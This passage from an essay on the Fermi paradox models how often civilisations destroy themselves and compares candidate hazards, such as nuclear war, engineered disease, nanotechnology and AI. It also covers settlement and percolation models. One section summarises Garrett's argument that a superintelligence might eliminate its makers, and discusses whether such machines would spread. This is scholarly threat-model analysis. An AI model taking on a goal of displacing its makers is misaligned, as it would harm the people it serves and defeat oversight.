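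Cooper's claim is more extreme than Sotos's example, because Cooper expects every species to die almost as soon as it can travel in space. For half of civilisations to die within ten years, EP would have to be about 0.07. With a million actors, each actor's yearly chance of destroying its civilisation would have to be one in 14 million.

Self-destruction can explain why nobody is here only if it happens before civilisations launch anything that could spread without them. In Sotos's example, 74 percent survive for 300 years. If they can build self-replicating probes by then, most will have the chance to launch them, and self-destruction does not explain the absence. The table gives the yearly risk at which an average of one civilisation in ten billion would survive until launch.

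| Time from the start of the danger to the first launch | EP needed | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.23 | 3 years |
| 300 years | 0.077 | 9 years |
| 1,000 years | 0.023 | 30 years |
| 10,000 years | 0.0023 | 300 years |

Sotos assumes that civilisations always develop advanced biotechnology before they begin to colonise other stars in earnest. The table shows that the length of the gap between the two also matters. If the gap is only a few centuries, biotechnology must destroy civilisations much faster than in Sotos's example for the explanation to work.

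### What changes the result

The model treats actors as independent, but people copy each other and join movements. If those who would end the civilisation act in groups of ten, and each person's yearly chance of acting stays the same, attacks come in a tenth as many years and the median lifetime rises from 700 to 7,000 years. But copying could shorten the lifetime if reports of a failed attack inspired people who would otherwise never have tried. A failed attack might instead frighten the civilisation into taking precautions.

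The assumption of constant risk matters more. If the yearly risk starts at 0.001 and halves every thousand years, the yearly risks add up to about 1.4 over all future time, and 24 percent of civilisations never destroy themselves. If it halves every century, 87 percent never do, which is close to what Sagan expected of civilisations that got through their first hundred years. But if the techniques become cheaper and more people can use them, the risk could rise. If it doubles every century, half of civilisations destroy themselves within about 250 years, and about one in 10⁶⁴ lasts a thousand years.

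Defences can lower the risk, but a fixed defence only delays a civilisation's destruction. Stopping nine attacks in ten divides P by ten and gives a median lifetime of 7,000 years, with the number of survivors halving every 7,000 years. To survive indefinitely, a civilisation must keep improving its defences faster than attackers improve their methods. Sotos's example of a constant risk effectively assumes that defences never gain a lasting advantage.

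The model also depends on the assumption that a single attack can reach everyone. A civilisation might instead have two self-sufficient worlds, each with a 0.001 risk of being destroyed in any year, and either able to resettle the other within 50 years. It would end only if both worlds died within 50 years of each other, which would happen about once in 10,000 years. This estimate too depends on the risks being independent, and a slow-acting pathogen could reach both worlds before anyone noticed it. Worlds around different stars would be harder to infect together, but a civilisation that has settled them has already begun to spread.

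A civilisation can last about ten times as long if attackers act in groups of ten, if defences stop nine attacks in ten, or if it has a second world. Dividing EP by ten raises the share of civilisations that last 55,000 years from one in 10²⁴ to about one in 245.

### When civilisations differ

The calculation that leaves one survivor in 10²⁴ uses the same EP for every civilisation. Real civilisations would presumably differ in their biology and politics, in how many of their members could destroy them, and in how many would want to. Over 55,000 years, such variation can leave more survivors than a tenfold cut in every civilisation's risk.

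An illustration shows how. Suppose that EP varies between civilisations, with an average that is still 0.001, and that its values follow an exponential distribution, in which low risks are common and high ones increasingly rare. This distribution is a convenient invention, not an estimate, because nobody knows how civilisations vary. Each civilisation with a yearly risk of r survives y years with probability e^(−ry). Averaging this over all values of r gives

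S = 1 / (1 + 0.001y)

*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the same formula, which it credits to Sozou, for a person who does not know how likely a delayed reward is to disappear.

| Years survived | Every civilisation has the average risk | Risk varies around the same average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 9% |
| 55,000 | One in 10²⁴ | 1.8% |
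| 1 million | One in 10⁴³⁴ | 0.1% |

The median lifetime rises only from about 700 years to 1,000, but nearly 2 percent of civilisations now last 55,000 years. The more dangerous civilisations die early, so the population becomes safer on average although no individual civilisation does. After 10,000 years, the average yearly risk among the survivors is one eleventh of what it was at the start. Sagan's prediction that survivors would be unlikely to destroy themselves could therefore come true even if none of them learned to reduce its risk.

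The size of the effect depends on how widely the risks vary. In the illustration, their standard deviation equals their mean. If the risks followed a gamma distribution with a standard deviation of half the mean, about one civilisation in 47,000 would last 55,000 years. With a standard deviation of a tenth of the mean, the share would be about one in 10¹⁹, still tens of thousands of times higher than when all the risks are equal.

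Sotos notes that variation among the actors within one civilisation has the opposite effect, slightly lowering survival if the average P stays the same. The civilisation survives a year only if no actor ends it, so its chance of survival is the product of each actor's chance of not ending it. For a given average, that product is largest when all the chances are equal. The difference is tiny. Even if one person carried the entire yearly risk of 0.001, the chance of surviving a year would be 0.999, compared with 0.9990005 if the risk were spread evenly. Across civilisations, by contrast, the expected number of survivors is a sum, because the destruction of one civilisation does not shorten the life of another.

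The exponential distribution favours long survival because it allows risks as close to zero as we like. If no civilisation could reduce its yearly risk below 0.0001, at most one in 245 would last 55,000 years. Out of ten billion, we would expect at most one to last 230,000. Anyone who explains the silence by self-destruction therefore has to show that even the safest civilisations face a substantial risk, including any whose members rarely quarrel or whose government watches every laboratory. Evidence about typical civilisations, or about humans, is not enough.

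*A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (2020) seems to disagree that variation is important, since it finds that the mean of L matters more than the shape of its distribution. That is right for the number of civilisations alive at one time, because N = BL depends only on the mean. But a few long-lived civilisations can greatly increase the mean. If lifetimes in the illustration are capped at a billion years, the average is almost 14,000 years, although half of the civilisations die within 1,000. More than three quarters of the civilisations alive at any moment would belong to the 2 percent that last at least 55,000 years.

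*Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) similarly argues that a few very long-lasting technosignatures could give us a good chance of detecting one even if nearly all the others were brief. The size of this effect depends on how quickly long lifetimes become rare. In the illustration, the number of civilisations falls with the square of their lifetime. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* reports an analysis of energy-intensive technosignatures in which the number falls at least that fast, and the first one we detect will probably have lasted less than a century.

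Some researchers use the absence of detected civilisations to limit L, the average lifespan of a technological civilisation. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, assume a million Earth-like planets that each produce one civilisation in about five billion years. A new civilisation then appears every 5,000 years on average, so the expected number existing at once is below one only if L is under 5,000 years.

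Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this is a limit, not a prediction. The limit depends on intelligence being common, so it is not evidence that civilisations die young. If only one in a thousand of these planets produced a civilisation, the same reasoning would allow lifetimes of five million years. They also accept that two civilisations could overlap without noticing each other if they lasted less than about 100,000 years.

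If civilisations lasted 14,000 years on average, as in the illustration, nearly three would exist in the Galaxy at any time, few enough for us to have missed them. The lack of visitors is harder to explain. Of the million civilisations the Galaxy would have produced, about 18,000 would have lasted at least 55,000 years. About 50 would have lasted at least twenty million years, long enough for their probes to cross the Galaxy at a hundredth of the speed of light.

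## Which technologies could end nearly every civilisation

To meet Bostrom's two conditions, near-universal discovery and near-certain disaster, a hazard would have to be one that nearly every civilisation develops. It would also have to leave no survivors able to rebuild, and strike before the civilisation settled other worlds or launched probes that could spread without it. Most of the proposed hazards could plausibly wreck a civilisation, but few could prevent it from recovering.

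### Nuclear war

Nuclear physics is the same everywhere, so a civilisation that can build starships can presumably build nuclear weapons, but very few individuals would control them. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, estimates that about two people could end our civilisation with them, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

If a civilisation needs a thousand years to launch its first self-replicating probe, and only one in ten billion lasts that long, then by Sotos's formula each of the two leaders must have a yearly chance of about one in 87 of starting the final war. That figure is not absurd, since von Hoerner's guess of a 10 percent risk every seven years works out at about one in 130 for each leader. It is harder to believe that every such war would kill everyone.

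*Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) puts the world's nuclear arsenals at about six million kilotonnes. It equates this to one 25-kilotonne weapon for every square kilometre of land, but this inverts the division. The correct figure is one kilotonne for every 25 square kilometres, about 600 times less. Near the Soviet test site that the paper uses for comparison, radiation from fallout dropped to background levels after about 100 days.

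Nuclear winter, in which dust and smoke block the sunlight, would last longer. Stevens and colleagues cite simulations in which severe effects continue for at least ten years. The effects are worst in the northern hemisphere, where the simulated war takes place. Survivors elsewhere could start again and would have millions of years to do so.

Bostrom's list of possible catastrophes includes a war fought with much larger weapons stockpiles than today's. Stevens and colleagues add that a spacefaring civilisation could do even more damage, for instance by redirecting asteroids. But a civilisation that can move asteroids may well already have people or machines away from its planet.

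### Engineered disease

Sotos gives a good reason to expect biotechnology in almost every civilisation. Evolution requires passing information from one generation to the next, and no process does this perfectly. Any evolved species will therefore suffer from something like genetic disease, and a species that wants to live will look for cures. The knowledge needed to cure these diseases can also be used to cause them. Sotos thinks civilisations have no such universal reason to develop nanotechnology.

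Far more people would also have access to genetic technology. Sotos counted about 180,000 researchers who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them could end civilisation, and had a one in 7.8 million chance of doing so each year, only one civilisation in ten billion would survive a thousand years.

Survivors are again the weak point of the argument. Sotos assumes that every attack succeeds, and counts a civilisation as dead once it can no longer communicate across space. A ruined society whose descendants rebuild would count as dead, but its collapse would not explain Fact A. Stevens and colleagues expect most epidemics to limit themselves, because a disease spreads less easily as the population shrinks. They think an engineered disease could cause extinction only if it were much worse than the cases they consider first.

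In Cooper's model of bioterrorism, the last few people can be very hard to kill. As Sotos describes it, the model starts with ten billion people, population growth of 2 percent a year, and a one-in-ten-million chance per person per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. That implies a thousand releases in the first year. Yet the species lasted 8,000 years on average before falling below 4,000 people, which Cooper counted as extinction.

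This is probably because would-be attackers die along with everyone else. With 300,000 people left, a release comes only about once every 33 years, and population growth can roughly make up the losses. If the attacks then stopped, the population could return to ten billion in about 500 years.

A civilisation would probably be able to engineer diseases before it could colonise other stars, because biotechnology is much easier. Sotos adds that medicine would by then have produced a large, crowded and mobile population on a single planet, the conditions in which contagion is most dangerous.

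### Self-replicating nanotechnology

Microscopic machines that build copies of themselves from living matter could in principle consume a planet's biosphere, an outcome known as "grey goo". Stevens and colleagues report an estimate by Freitas that such machines could convert a quarter of the Earth's biomass within a few weeks. Freitas also calculated that they would give off enough heat to alert defenders.

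An accident with self-copying machines seems easy to avoid. Stevens and colleagues cite Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler, who argue that machines able to copy themselves without outside control are probably not the most efficient way to manufacture things. A central computer directing production would be safer and cheaper. Deliberate attacks are harder to rule out, but they would have to defeat the defences of every civilisation.

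Bostrom suggests that self-replicating probes might use nanotechnology to build their copies. A civilisation that can make machines that consume forests may therefore be close to making probes that copy themselves from asteroid material. That would also leave very little time for the machines to destroy the civilisation before it could launch probes.

### Dangerous physics experiments

Bostrom also lists high-energy physics experiments. If some natural line of research led to an experiment that destroyed the planet, no one would survive. Peaceful politics would be no protection, and a careful civilisation might run the experiment as readily as a reckless one. Such an experiment would be an excellent filter, but there is no reason to believe that one exists.

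There is some reason to doubt that a physics experiment could destroy a planet. Cosmic rays, some with more energy than any accelerator yet built can produce, have struck the Moon, the planets and the stars for billions of years, and those bodies are still there. This evidence would not apply to an experiment that did something that never happens in nature, and such an experiment might be possible. But to end nearly every civilisation, it would also have to be within reach of those that had not yet left their planet, which rules out the largest and most exotic machines.

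### Damage to climate and resources

Any civilisation that uses large amounts of energy will change its planet. Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2018), in *The Anthropocene Generalized*, modelled a population that grows by consuming resources but makes its planet less suitable for itself in the process. One version of the model has a single resource, another has two resources whose use does different amounts of damage, and in a third the damage can cause further damage.

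In all three versions, some populations settled at a sustainable level, others overshot and partly died off, and others collapsed towards zero. In Scientific American's *Alien Anthropocene*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank explains that some populations stabilised only after 90 percent of their members had died. In other runs, the civilisation switched to a cleaner source of energy and conditions improved for a while, but it still collapsed. According to a University of Rochester summary, it is not clear that the species itself dies out in these collapses.

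The models show what could happen, but not how often it would happen. They also include civilisations that survive, so they do not describe a hazard that destroys nearly every civilisation.

Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, used an explicit climate model in which people burn fuel, the carbon dioxide warms the planet, and the warming raises the death rate. They fitted it to the Earth's population and temperature since 1820, then varied the planet's distance from its star and its initial carbon dioxide. Warming cut population growth short across a significant part of the range of distances and carbon dioxide levels.

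Once the planet's capacity limits growth, the population N changes at the rate

dN/dt = R₀(N_max − N) − R₀N((T − T₀)/ΔT)²

R₀ is the original growth rate, N_max the largest population the planet can feed, T − T₀ the warming, and ΔT the civilisation's tolerance for warming, which they set at 5 degrees for the Earth. If the population has time to adjust, the two terms balance when

N = N_max / (1 + ((T − T₀)/ΔT)²)

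Warming of 5 degrees therefore halves the population, and 15 degrees cuts it to a tenth. Warming of 15 degrees would require about 42 times the original amount of carbon dioxide, according to the approximation Savitch and colleagues use for the Earth's climate.

In Savitch and colleagues' model, the planet keeps warming for as long as anyone is alive, because nobody changes fuel, the fuel never runs out, and nothing removes the carbon dioxide. They say they left out the civilisation's response because they wanted to know how often the problem arises. Their result supports the view that many civilisations would face a climate crisis, but extinction follows only if nobody ever reacts.

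Running out of fuel is a better reason to expect a permanent collapse, since survivors would have to industrialise again without easily reached coal and oil. But a permanent collapse would require them to keep failing for millions of years, even though they could still get energy from wood, rivers, wind and sunlight.

Civilisations might also trap themselves by polluting the space around their planet. Stevens and colleagues describe a chain reaction in which colliding satellites produce fragments that cause more collisions, until low orbits become impassable. This would stop launches, though it need not kill anyone. But the debris could clear within about 100,000 years, a short delay compared with the age of the Galaxy.

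### Artificial intelligence before settlement

The astronomer Garrett argues that civilisations develop artificial intelligence before they can protect themselves from it by living on several planets (*Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations in the universe rare?*, 2024).

Garrett describes two dangers from AI. Rival groups might give AI control of weapons, and decisions made at machine speed might then escalate a conflict into nuclear war. Later, a superintelligence far more capable than its makers might eliminate them because they need so much energy and space and are of little use to it.

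Settlements on several worlds could learn from one another's failures and test dangerous systems in isolation. But AI depends mostly on computation and can help to improve itself, while space travel is constrained by energy, materials and a hostile environment. Garrett expects superintelligence within decades and a self-sufficient settlement only after many decades or centuries. If other civilisations develop the two technologies in the same order, they would remain detectable for only about 100 to 200 years.

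Garrett's optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation give one new civilisation every hundred years. The Galaxy would then contain only one or two at a time, few enough that our searches could have missed them.

One strength of the argument that AI destroys civilisations is that it could apply to nearly all of them. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, points out that a self-replicating probe needs a capable AI to run it. A civilisation that avoided AI might escape the danger, but it would probably not fill the Galaxy with probes.

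A short average lifetime is not enough to explain Fact A, though. If one civilisation arose every hundred years, a hundred million would arise over ten billion years. If they faced a constant risk of destruction and lasted 200 years on average, about 0.7 percent of them, or some 670,000, would last a thousand years. Garrett's argument therefore holds only if AI destroys almost all civilisations by a certain age, rather than posing a constant risk.

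### The machines left behind

A larger problem with AI as the filter is that a superintelligence might kill its makers and then spread through the Galaxy. In a remark quoted in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015), Hanson said the disaster cannot be an unfriendly super-AI "because that should be visible". The essay argues that such a machine would itself be the expanding, lasting life whose absence the filter is supposed to explain. If AI often replaced its makers, we should see the replacements, or they should already have reached us.

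*The great filter is early or AI is hard* argues that an AI could easily colonise the universe, so whatever keeps the universe empty must act before civilisations build one. Even if this is right, AI could kill every species that builds it, and the sky would still be empty if hardly any species got that far.

Garrett concedes much of this, saying that a machine civilisation would be especially well adapted to space travel and could spread throughout the Galaxy. Garrett treats the absence of such civilisations as further evidence of a filter. But if machines that outlast their makers count as part of the civilisation, it does not end when the makers die, so something must also stop the machines.

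A civilisation and its AI might both perish, as in Garrett's nuclear war. The disaster would have to come after AI can destroy a civilisation but before machines can survive without one. Ellery's distinction between kinds of AI suggests how such a period could arise. Ellery argues that systems built on language models suit the human social world but lack the physical interaction with their surroundings that a probe needs. Such an AI might help to start a war but be unable to run the mines and factories it needs to survive.

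The difficulty is that this period might be short. If it lasts 50 years, each of the hundred million civilisations would have to face a nearly one in three chance of destroying itself every year for only one to survive. A longer period would require a lower annual risk, but it would also give cautious civilisations more time to prepare.

Machines that had replaced their makers might also die out. Sotos suggests that an epidemic of malicious software could end a machine civilisation, perhaps fairly easily, because designed software is less varied than living things. This too would have to happen before any machines left their home system.

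Another possibility is that the machines survive but do not want to expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) attributes a version of this idea to Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that civilisations will leave more of their decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in expansion if the main motives for it are prestige and romance. A commenter on *The great filter is early or AI is hard* suggests that makers who wanted to control an AI might have restricted it to a single source of resources, so that it took no interest in anything else.

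Ivliev replies that a rational AI would still have reasons to expand, such as insurance against local disasters, scientific observation and the preservation of knowledge. Expansion would also take very few resources. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light years. Ivliev expects this expansion to be quiet, which might explain why we have not noticed it.

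Popov's reply gives a reason why some machines would stay at home, but it works only if all of them would, including those whose makers wanted them to explore and those whose goals came from a mistake. An AI whose goals concerned only its own planet might still place a copy of itself far away as insurance. Almost any goal that requires the machine to keep existing gives it some reason to spread.

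Garrett has since moved towards a different explanation. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggests that civilisations driven by AI may be common and long-lived but use technology that we can detect only briefly. If their technology improves at a rate α, and we can detect only levels between K_min and K_max, they remain detectable for

τ_d = (1/α) ln(K_max/K_min)

Garrett assumes that the highest detectable level of technology is a million times the lowest. A civilisation would then be detectable for about 500 years if its technology doubled every 25 years, about 100 years if it doubled every five years, and about 20 years if it doubled every year.

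If civilisations are detectable for 100 to 200 years, the Galaxy should contain one or two that we could detect, as in the 2024 paper. We therefore cannot tell from the silence whether civilisations died or simply moved beyond radio. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, accepts that huge structures and their waste heat could remain visible for much longer. The new explanation also makes Fact A harder to account for, because it implies a Galaxy full of old, capable machine civilisations that had plenty of time to come here.

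### Population decline

A civilisation might also die out because its members have too few children. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, expects this wherever a species evolves to have few offspring because it has no predators, medicine keeps more of them alive, contraception gives parents a choice, and a comfortable life makes other activities more attractive than raising children.

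On Earth, the average number of births per woman fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. A population needs about 2.1 to stay steady. If the average settles at f, each generation is roughly f/2.1 times the size of the one before. Dougan projects a long-term average of 1.35, which shrinks the population tenfold about every 150 years. The table also gives Dougan's extreme case of 0.6.

| People left | Year, at 1.35 births per woman | Year, at 0.6 births per woman |
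|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2549 | 2273 |
| 1 million | 2700 | 2327 |
| 10,000 | 3002 | 2434 |
| 1 | 3607 | 2647 |

These dates assume that everyone keeps following the average. If instead 1 percent of ten billion people belong to groups that average 2.5 births, as do their children, and generations last 29 years, these groups outnumber everyone else after about 220 years. The total population falls to around 670 million, then grows, and is back at ten billion less than 800 years after the start.

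This recovery depends on the children keeping their parents' habits, and many may not. But with contraception, people who particularly want children leave more descendants than those who don't, so evolution would tend to favour that desire. Dougan replies that no advanced economy has reversed a falling birth rate. That evidence covers only a few generations of one species, and the explanation works only if the decline continues until almost every civilisation dies out.

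Population decline is also slow. At 1.35 births per woman, a billion people would still be alive around 2250, nearly as many as in 1820. Humanity would have centuries to launch probes, though Dougan suggests an ageing population might lose the workers and inventors it needs to do so.

Dougan recognises that machines could continue without their makers, but argues that they will never become conscious and will stop working when nobody needs them. Dougan's evidence is that we do not see machines colonising the Galaxy. This is circular, because the theory is supposed to explain the absence of machines. A probe also may not need to be conscious. It only has to copy itself and launch the copies, and it could keep doing so after its makers had died.

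### How the hazards compare

Engineered disease comes closest to meeting all three requirements, but only if attacks leave nobody able to rebuild.

| Hazard | Would nearly everyone develop or face it? | Would it leave nobody to recover? | Would it strike before expansion? | As an explanation of Fact A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably | Unlikely | Probably | Weak |
| Engineered disease | Very likely | Doubtful | Probably | Possible, but demanding |
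| Nanotechnology | Uncertain | Possible | Doubtful | Weak |
| Physics experiments | Unknown | Yes, if the planet goes | Unknown | No evidence for it |
| Climate and resources | Likely | Unlikely | Probably | Weak |
| AI that dies with its makers | Likely | Possible | Only in a limited period | Possible, but demanding |
| AI that outlives its makers | Likely | No, the machines remain | Only if none of them ever spreads | Weak |
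| Population decline | Uncertain | Unlikely | Doubtful | Weak |

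## The view that civilisations exist but stay small, slow or unnoticed

Civilisations could survive their own technology, make no effort to hide, and still never reach us or catch our attention. They might spread in patches that leave us out, stop growing, lose interest in exploring, sleep until conditions improve, or send out machines too small for us to notice.

### Settlement that leaves gaps

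Geoffrey Landis, who worked at a NASA research centre, wanted an explanation that did not require every civilisation to have the same motives. He proposed one based on percolation theory, which describes how a liquid spreads through a porous material. It appeared in NASA's symposium proceedings *Vision-21* (1993) and in a journal in 1998.

Landis assumed that ships have a limited range, so settlers can reach only N suitable stars from any one system. Each colony soon develops its own culture because its founders are light years away. A colony has a probability P of founding colonies of its own. Otherwise it stays at home, and nobody else can take over its system.

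If the systems form a cubic grid, each has six neighbours. A new colony's founders came from one of them, which leaves five to settle. If routes never crossed, settlement would continue as long as more than one of those five, on average, became a coloniser, so P would have to be above 1/5. On a real grid, settlers often reach systems that others have already taken, which raises the critical value of P to 0.311.

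Below the critical value of P, every wave of settlement stops after a finite number of colonies, surrounded by colonies that don't expand. Well above it, settlers reach all but small pockets. Close to it, settled and empty regions can be any size. Landis counted five suitable stars within 30 light years of the Sun and guessed that P was 1/3, because humanity seemed equally likely to destroy itself, to survive without expanding, or to reach the stars. A simulation with six neighbours per system and P at 1/3, just above the critical value, left large, irregular voids.

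The voids depend heavily on how far ships can travel. With six neighbours and P at 1/3, the chance that all of a system's neighbours stay at home is (2/3)⁶, or 9 percent, in which case nobody ever visits the system. Ships with twice the range, 60 light years, could reach about 40 suitable stars instead of five. The chance that all 40 stay at home is about one in eleven million.

Later models give different results for the voids. Wiley (2011) objected in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that reasonable extensions of Landis's model completely change its behaviour. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (2014) describes a version by Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman that also lets settlers move diagonally, which gives each system up to 26 neighbours. It still produced voids, but they were at most about thirty light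 years across, enough to contain a few dozen stars. If we lived in the middle of one, the nearest colonies would be about 15 light years away. That might explain why nobody is here, but it would make the Great Silence more surprising.

Landis also ignored the motion of the stars, which changes every system's neighbours within about a million years. He defended this by arguing that a civilisation that has gone that long without colonising has probably become stable and lost any urge to start.

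### Stars that move and settlements that die

Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, included the moving stars. Their title refers to a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson in which a world that looks habitable turns out to be impossible to settle. They therefore assumed that only a fraction f of systems can be settled, and ran 117 simulations of the long-term outcome with these values:

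| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Range of a probe | 10 light years |
| Speed of a probe | 1% of the speed of light |
| Typical speed of the stars | 30 kilometres per second |
| Density of stars | 0.0023 per cubic light year |
| Systems in each run | 10,000 |
| Fraction that can be settled, f | Varied |
| Average lifetime of a settlement, T_s | Varied |

If the stars stood still, settlers with this range could reach the whole Galaxy only if f was above about 38 percent. With fewer suitable worlds, most settlements would have nowhere to go. But a settlement that waits will eventually drift within range of a new world, after an average time of

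T_c = 1 / (π f ρ d² v)

where ρ is the density of stars, d the probe's range and v the stars' typical speed. This comes to about 14,000 years divided by f, or some 460,000 years if 3 percent of systems are suitable.

Stellar motion also limits how long settlement can take to cross the Galaxy. The fastest stars move at roughly 100 kilometres per second and carry their settlements with them, so a crossing takes at most about 300 million years, no matter how slow the ships are or how rare suitable worlds are. Distance alone therefore cannot keep part of the Galaxy empty for billions of years, and Landis's voids would last only if the civilisations around them never regained an interest in settling.

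Gaps can reappear if settlements die. Let X be the share of suitable worlds with a living settlement, and T_l the average time a settlement takes to launch a probe at another suitable world. Then

dX/dt = X(1 − X)/T_l − X/T_s

The first term counts new settlements, which need an empty world to land on, and the second counts deaths. The two terms balance when X = 1 − T_l/T_s. If settlements last twice as long as they take to launch, half of the suitable worlds are occupied at any time. A settlement dies in this model when it can no longer launch probes because its people are extinct, have run out of resources, or have permanently lost interest.

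Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues then estimated the chance that nobody had settled the Earth in the last million years. It was about 10 percent if 3 percent of worlds were suitable and settlements lasted a million years. The chance was higher in some runs where settlements died out faster than they could find new worlds. The equation predicted that no settlements would survive in these runs, but clusters persisted where suitable worlds happened to be close enough for settlers from one to keep resettling another. In a run with a few clusters of tens of systems, the chance of going a million years without a settlement was about 89 percent.

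A million years is a short time for this purpose. The paper uses it because of the length of its simulations, and calls it a lower limit. In the first example, the model's formulas imply that about 65 percent of suitable worlds are occupied, and that the chance of the Earth staying empty for ten million years is below one in a hundred million. Even the 89 percent case implies roughly 500 settlements over the Earth's history, if the odds are the same in every million years.

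Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues reply that old settlements might leave no evidence. A colony that lasted 10,000 years about four billion years ago would almost certainly not show up in the rocks. This is plausible for one brief colony but much less so for hundreds, any of which might have disrupted the evolution that led to us.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues' other suggestion is stronger. They propose that the Earth may be unsuitable for settlement, because its biology is incompatible with the settlers' or because the settlers avoid planets that already have life. But in that case gaps between settlements aren't needed to explain why the Earth is unsettled, and the stars around us could be full of settlements. They accept this, and think that such a Galaxy should contain many detectable civilisations and that searches so far could easily have missed most of them.

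Settlement might also take too much energy for anyone to keep up. Stephen Ashworth estimated that a ship carrying 10,000 people at a twentieth of the speed of light would need 6,900 zettajoules, or about six years' energy for a civilisation of 900 billion people spread across a whole planetary system. A civilisation that lost several such ships might well give up.

### Growth that has to stop

Hart's argument assumed that other civilisations would spread through the Galaxy as humans spread across the Earth. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, object that human expansion is a poor guide because it may not last. Exponential growth uses up resources faster than nature replaces them, and many societies that grew this way collapsed. Other human populations, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, have never grown exponentially and are no less intelligent.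 The absence of visitors therefore rules out only civilisations that grow fast and keep doing so. There could still be many that grow slowly or have collapsed.

Exponential growth cannot continue forever, even among the stars. Suppose a civilisation's needs grow by 1 percent a year and its settlers travel at the speed of light. The number of stars they can reach grows with the cube of time, which at first outpaces their needs. But after about 1,800 years, their needs have grown some 60 million times, and the stars within reach can no longer meet them. Real settlers would travel more slowly and run short sooner.

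But filling the Galaxy does not require fast growth. It takes 37 doublings, which over ten billion years means one every 270 million years, or annual growth of less than a millionth of a percent. Any civilisation that founds a single lasting colony every hundred million years is growing faster than this, at a rate nobody would call unsustainable. Slow growth can therefore explain Fact A only if there is almost no growth at all.

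William Newman and Carl Sagan argued in 1981 that long-lived civilisations would have low population growth and therefore little reason to settle other systems. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues answer that population pressure is probably not the motive for settlement, since ships cannot carry enough people to relieve a crowded planet. They add that population pressure probably does not explain most migrations on Earth either.

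Collapse on the home planet from growing too fast answers Fermi's question only if it happens before the civilisation launches anything, as with other forms of self-destruction. If a civilisation collapses after settling thousands of systems, the cause has to reach all of them, even though they may be out of contact for centuries at a time. Haqq-Misra and Baum allow for a "graveyard civilization" that once filled the Galaxy, but its ruins should then be everywhere.

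Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose a reason why growth would end at about our stage. Studies of cities find that their productivity and energy use rise more than in proportion to their population. If growth feeds on itself in this way, it follows a law such as

dN/dt = aN^β, with β above 1

With β at 1.15, for example, each doubling takes about 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes 50 years, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 500 years. Infinite growth is impossible, so a crisis must come before then, and the society either collapses or finds an innovation that restarts the process. The crises then come at ever shorter intervals. Wong and Bartlett expect that a planet whose inhabitants have in effect become one connected city will eventually face crises faster than it can innovate, which they call asymptotic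 burnout.

A civilisation that sees the danger in time can avoid it by aiming for stability instead of growth, which is the "homeostatic awakening" of the title. It might then last a very long time without building anything visible from another star.

A published comment, *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, argues that Wong and Bartlett underestimate a third possibility, in which growth continues through occasional reorganisations. Humanity's own population is not good evidence for Wong and Bartlett's model. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a curve in which the population reached infinity in 2026. Their curve failed mostly because people chose smaller families, not because anyone foresaw a burnout. This slowdown does suggest that stability is achievable, but a civilisation that stopped growing at home could still have the curiosity and resources to send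 a probe.

### A plateau, and a loss of interest

Civilisations might also lose their curiosity. In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet (2025) looks for the least dramatic explanation, following a principle of "radical mundanity". Corbet assumes that technology stops improving at a level above ours but far below what enclosing a star would require, and that the Galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations that have reached this plateau.

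Corbet cites three signs that a plateau may be near: studies finding that scientific papers and patents have become less disruptive, a slowdown in the improvement of computer chips, and a fall in American energy use per person since 1979. These cover a few decades of one species' history, so they are weak evidence of where technology must stop. The physical argument is better because, if there is no undiscovered physics as useful as electricity was, every civilisation meets the same limits, whatever its biology or politics.

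Corbet assumes there are about 100,000 civilisations, the midpoint in orders of magnitude between one and roughly the number of stars, and acknowledges that this choice is arbitrary. Corbet also argues that we should not expect to be unique, but any civilisation would find that it exists, even if it were the only one.

On the technological plateau, nobody builds giant structures or runs powerful beacons for millions of years. Civilisations can still send self-replicating probes, but Corbet thinks they would eventually stop, because the probes might turn on their makers and each new civilisation they find has roughly the same technology as the last. Corbet assumes that after 100 encounters, boredom and fear outweigh what is left to learn. If the Galaxy has 100,000 civilisations and probes advance at a thousandth of the speed of light, a civilisation would meet its hundredth neighbour after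 1.85 million years, when its probes had travelled about 1,800 light years. By then it would have explored only 0.1 percent of the Galaxy.

Limited exploration by each civilisation does not explain why no probe has come here. If each of 100,000 civilisations explores 0.1 percent of the Galaxy, then on average a hundred of them would have sent probes through any given region, including ours. Corbet recognises that the explored regions overlap, and adds that the Earth would be of little interest to anyone who had seen many living planets. But the probes would have to come here to find that out, and any that built copies of themselves from local asteroids might leave traces.

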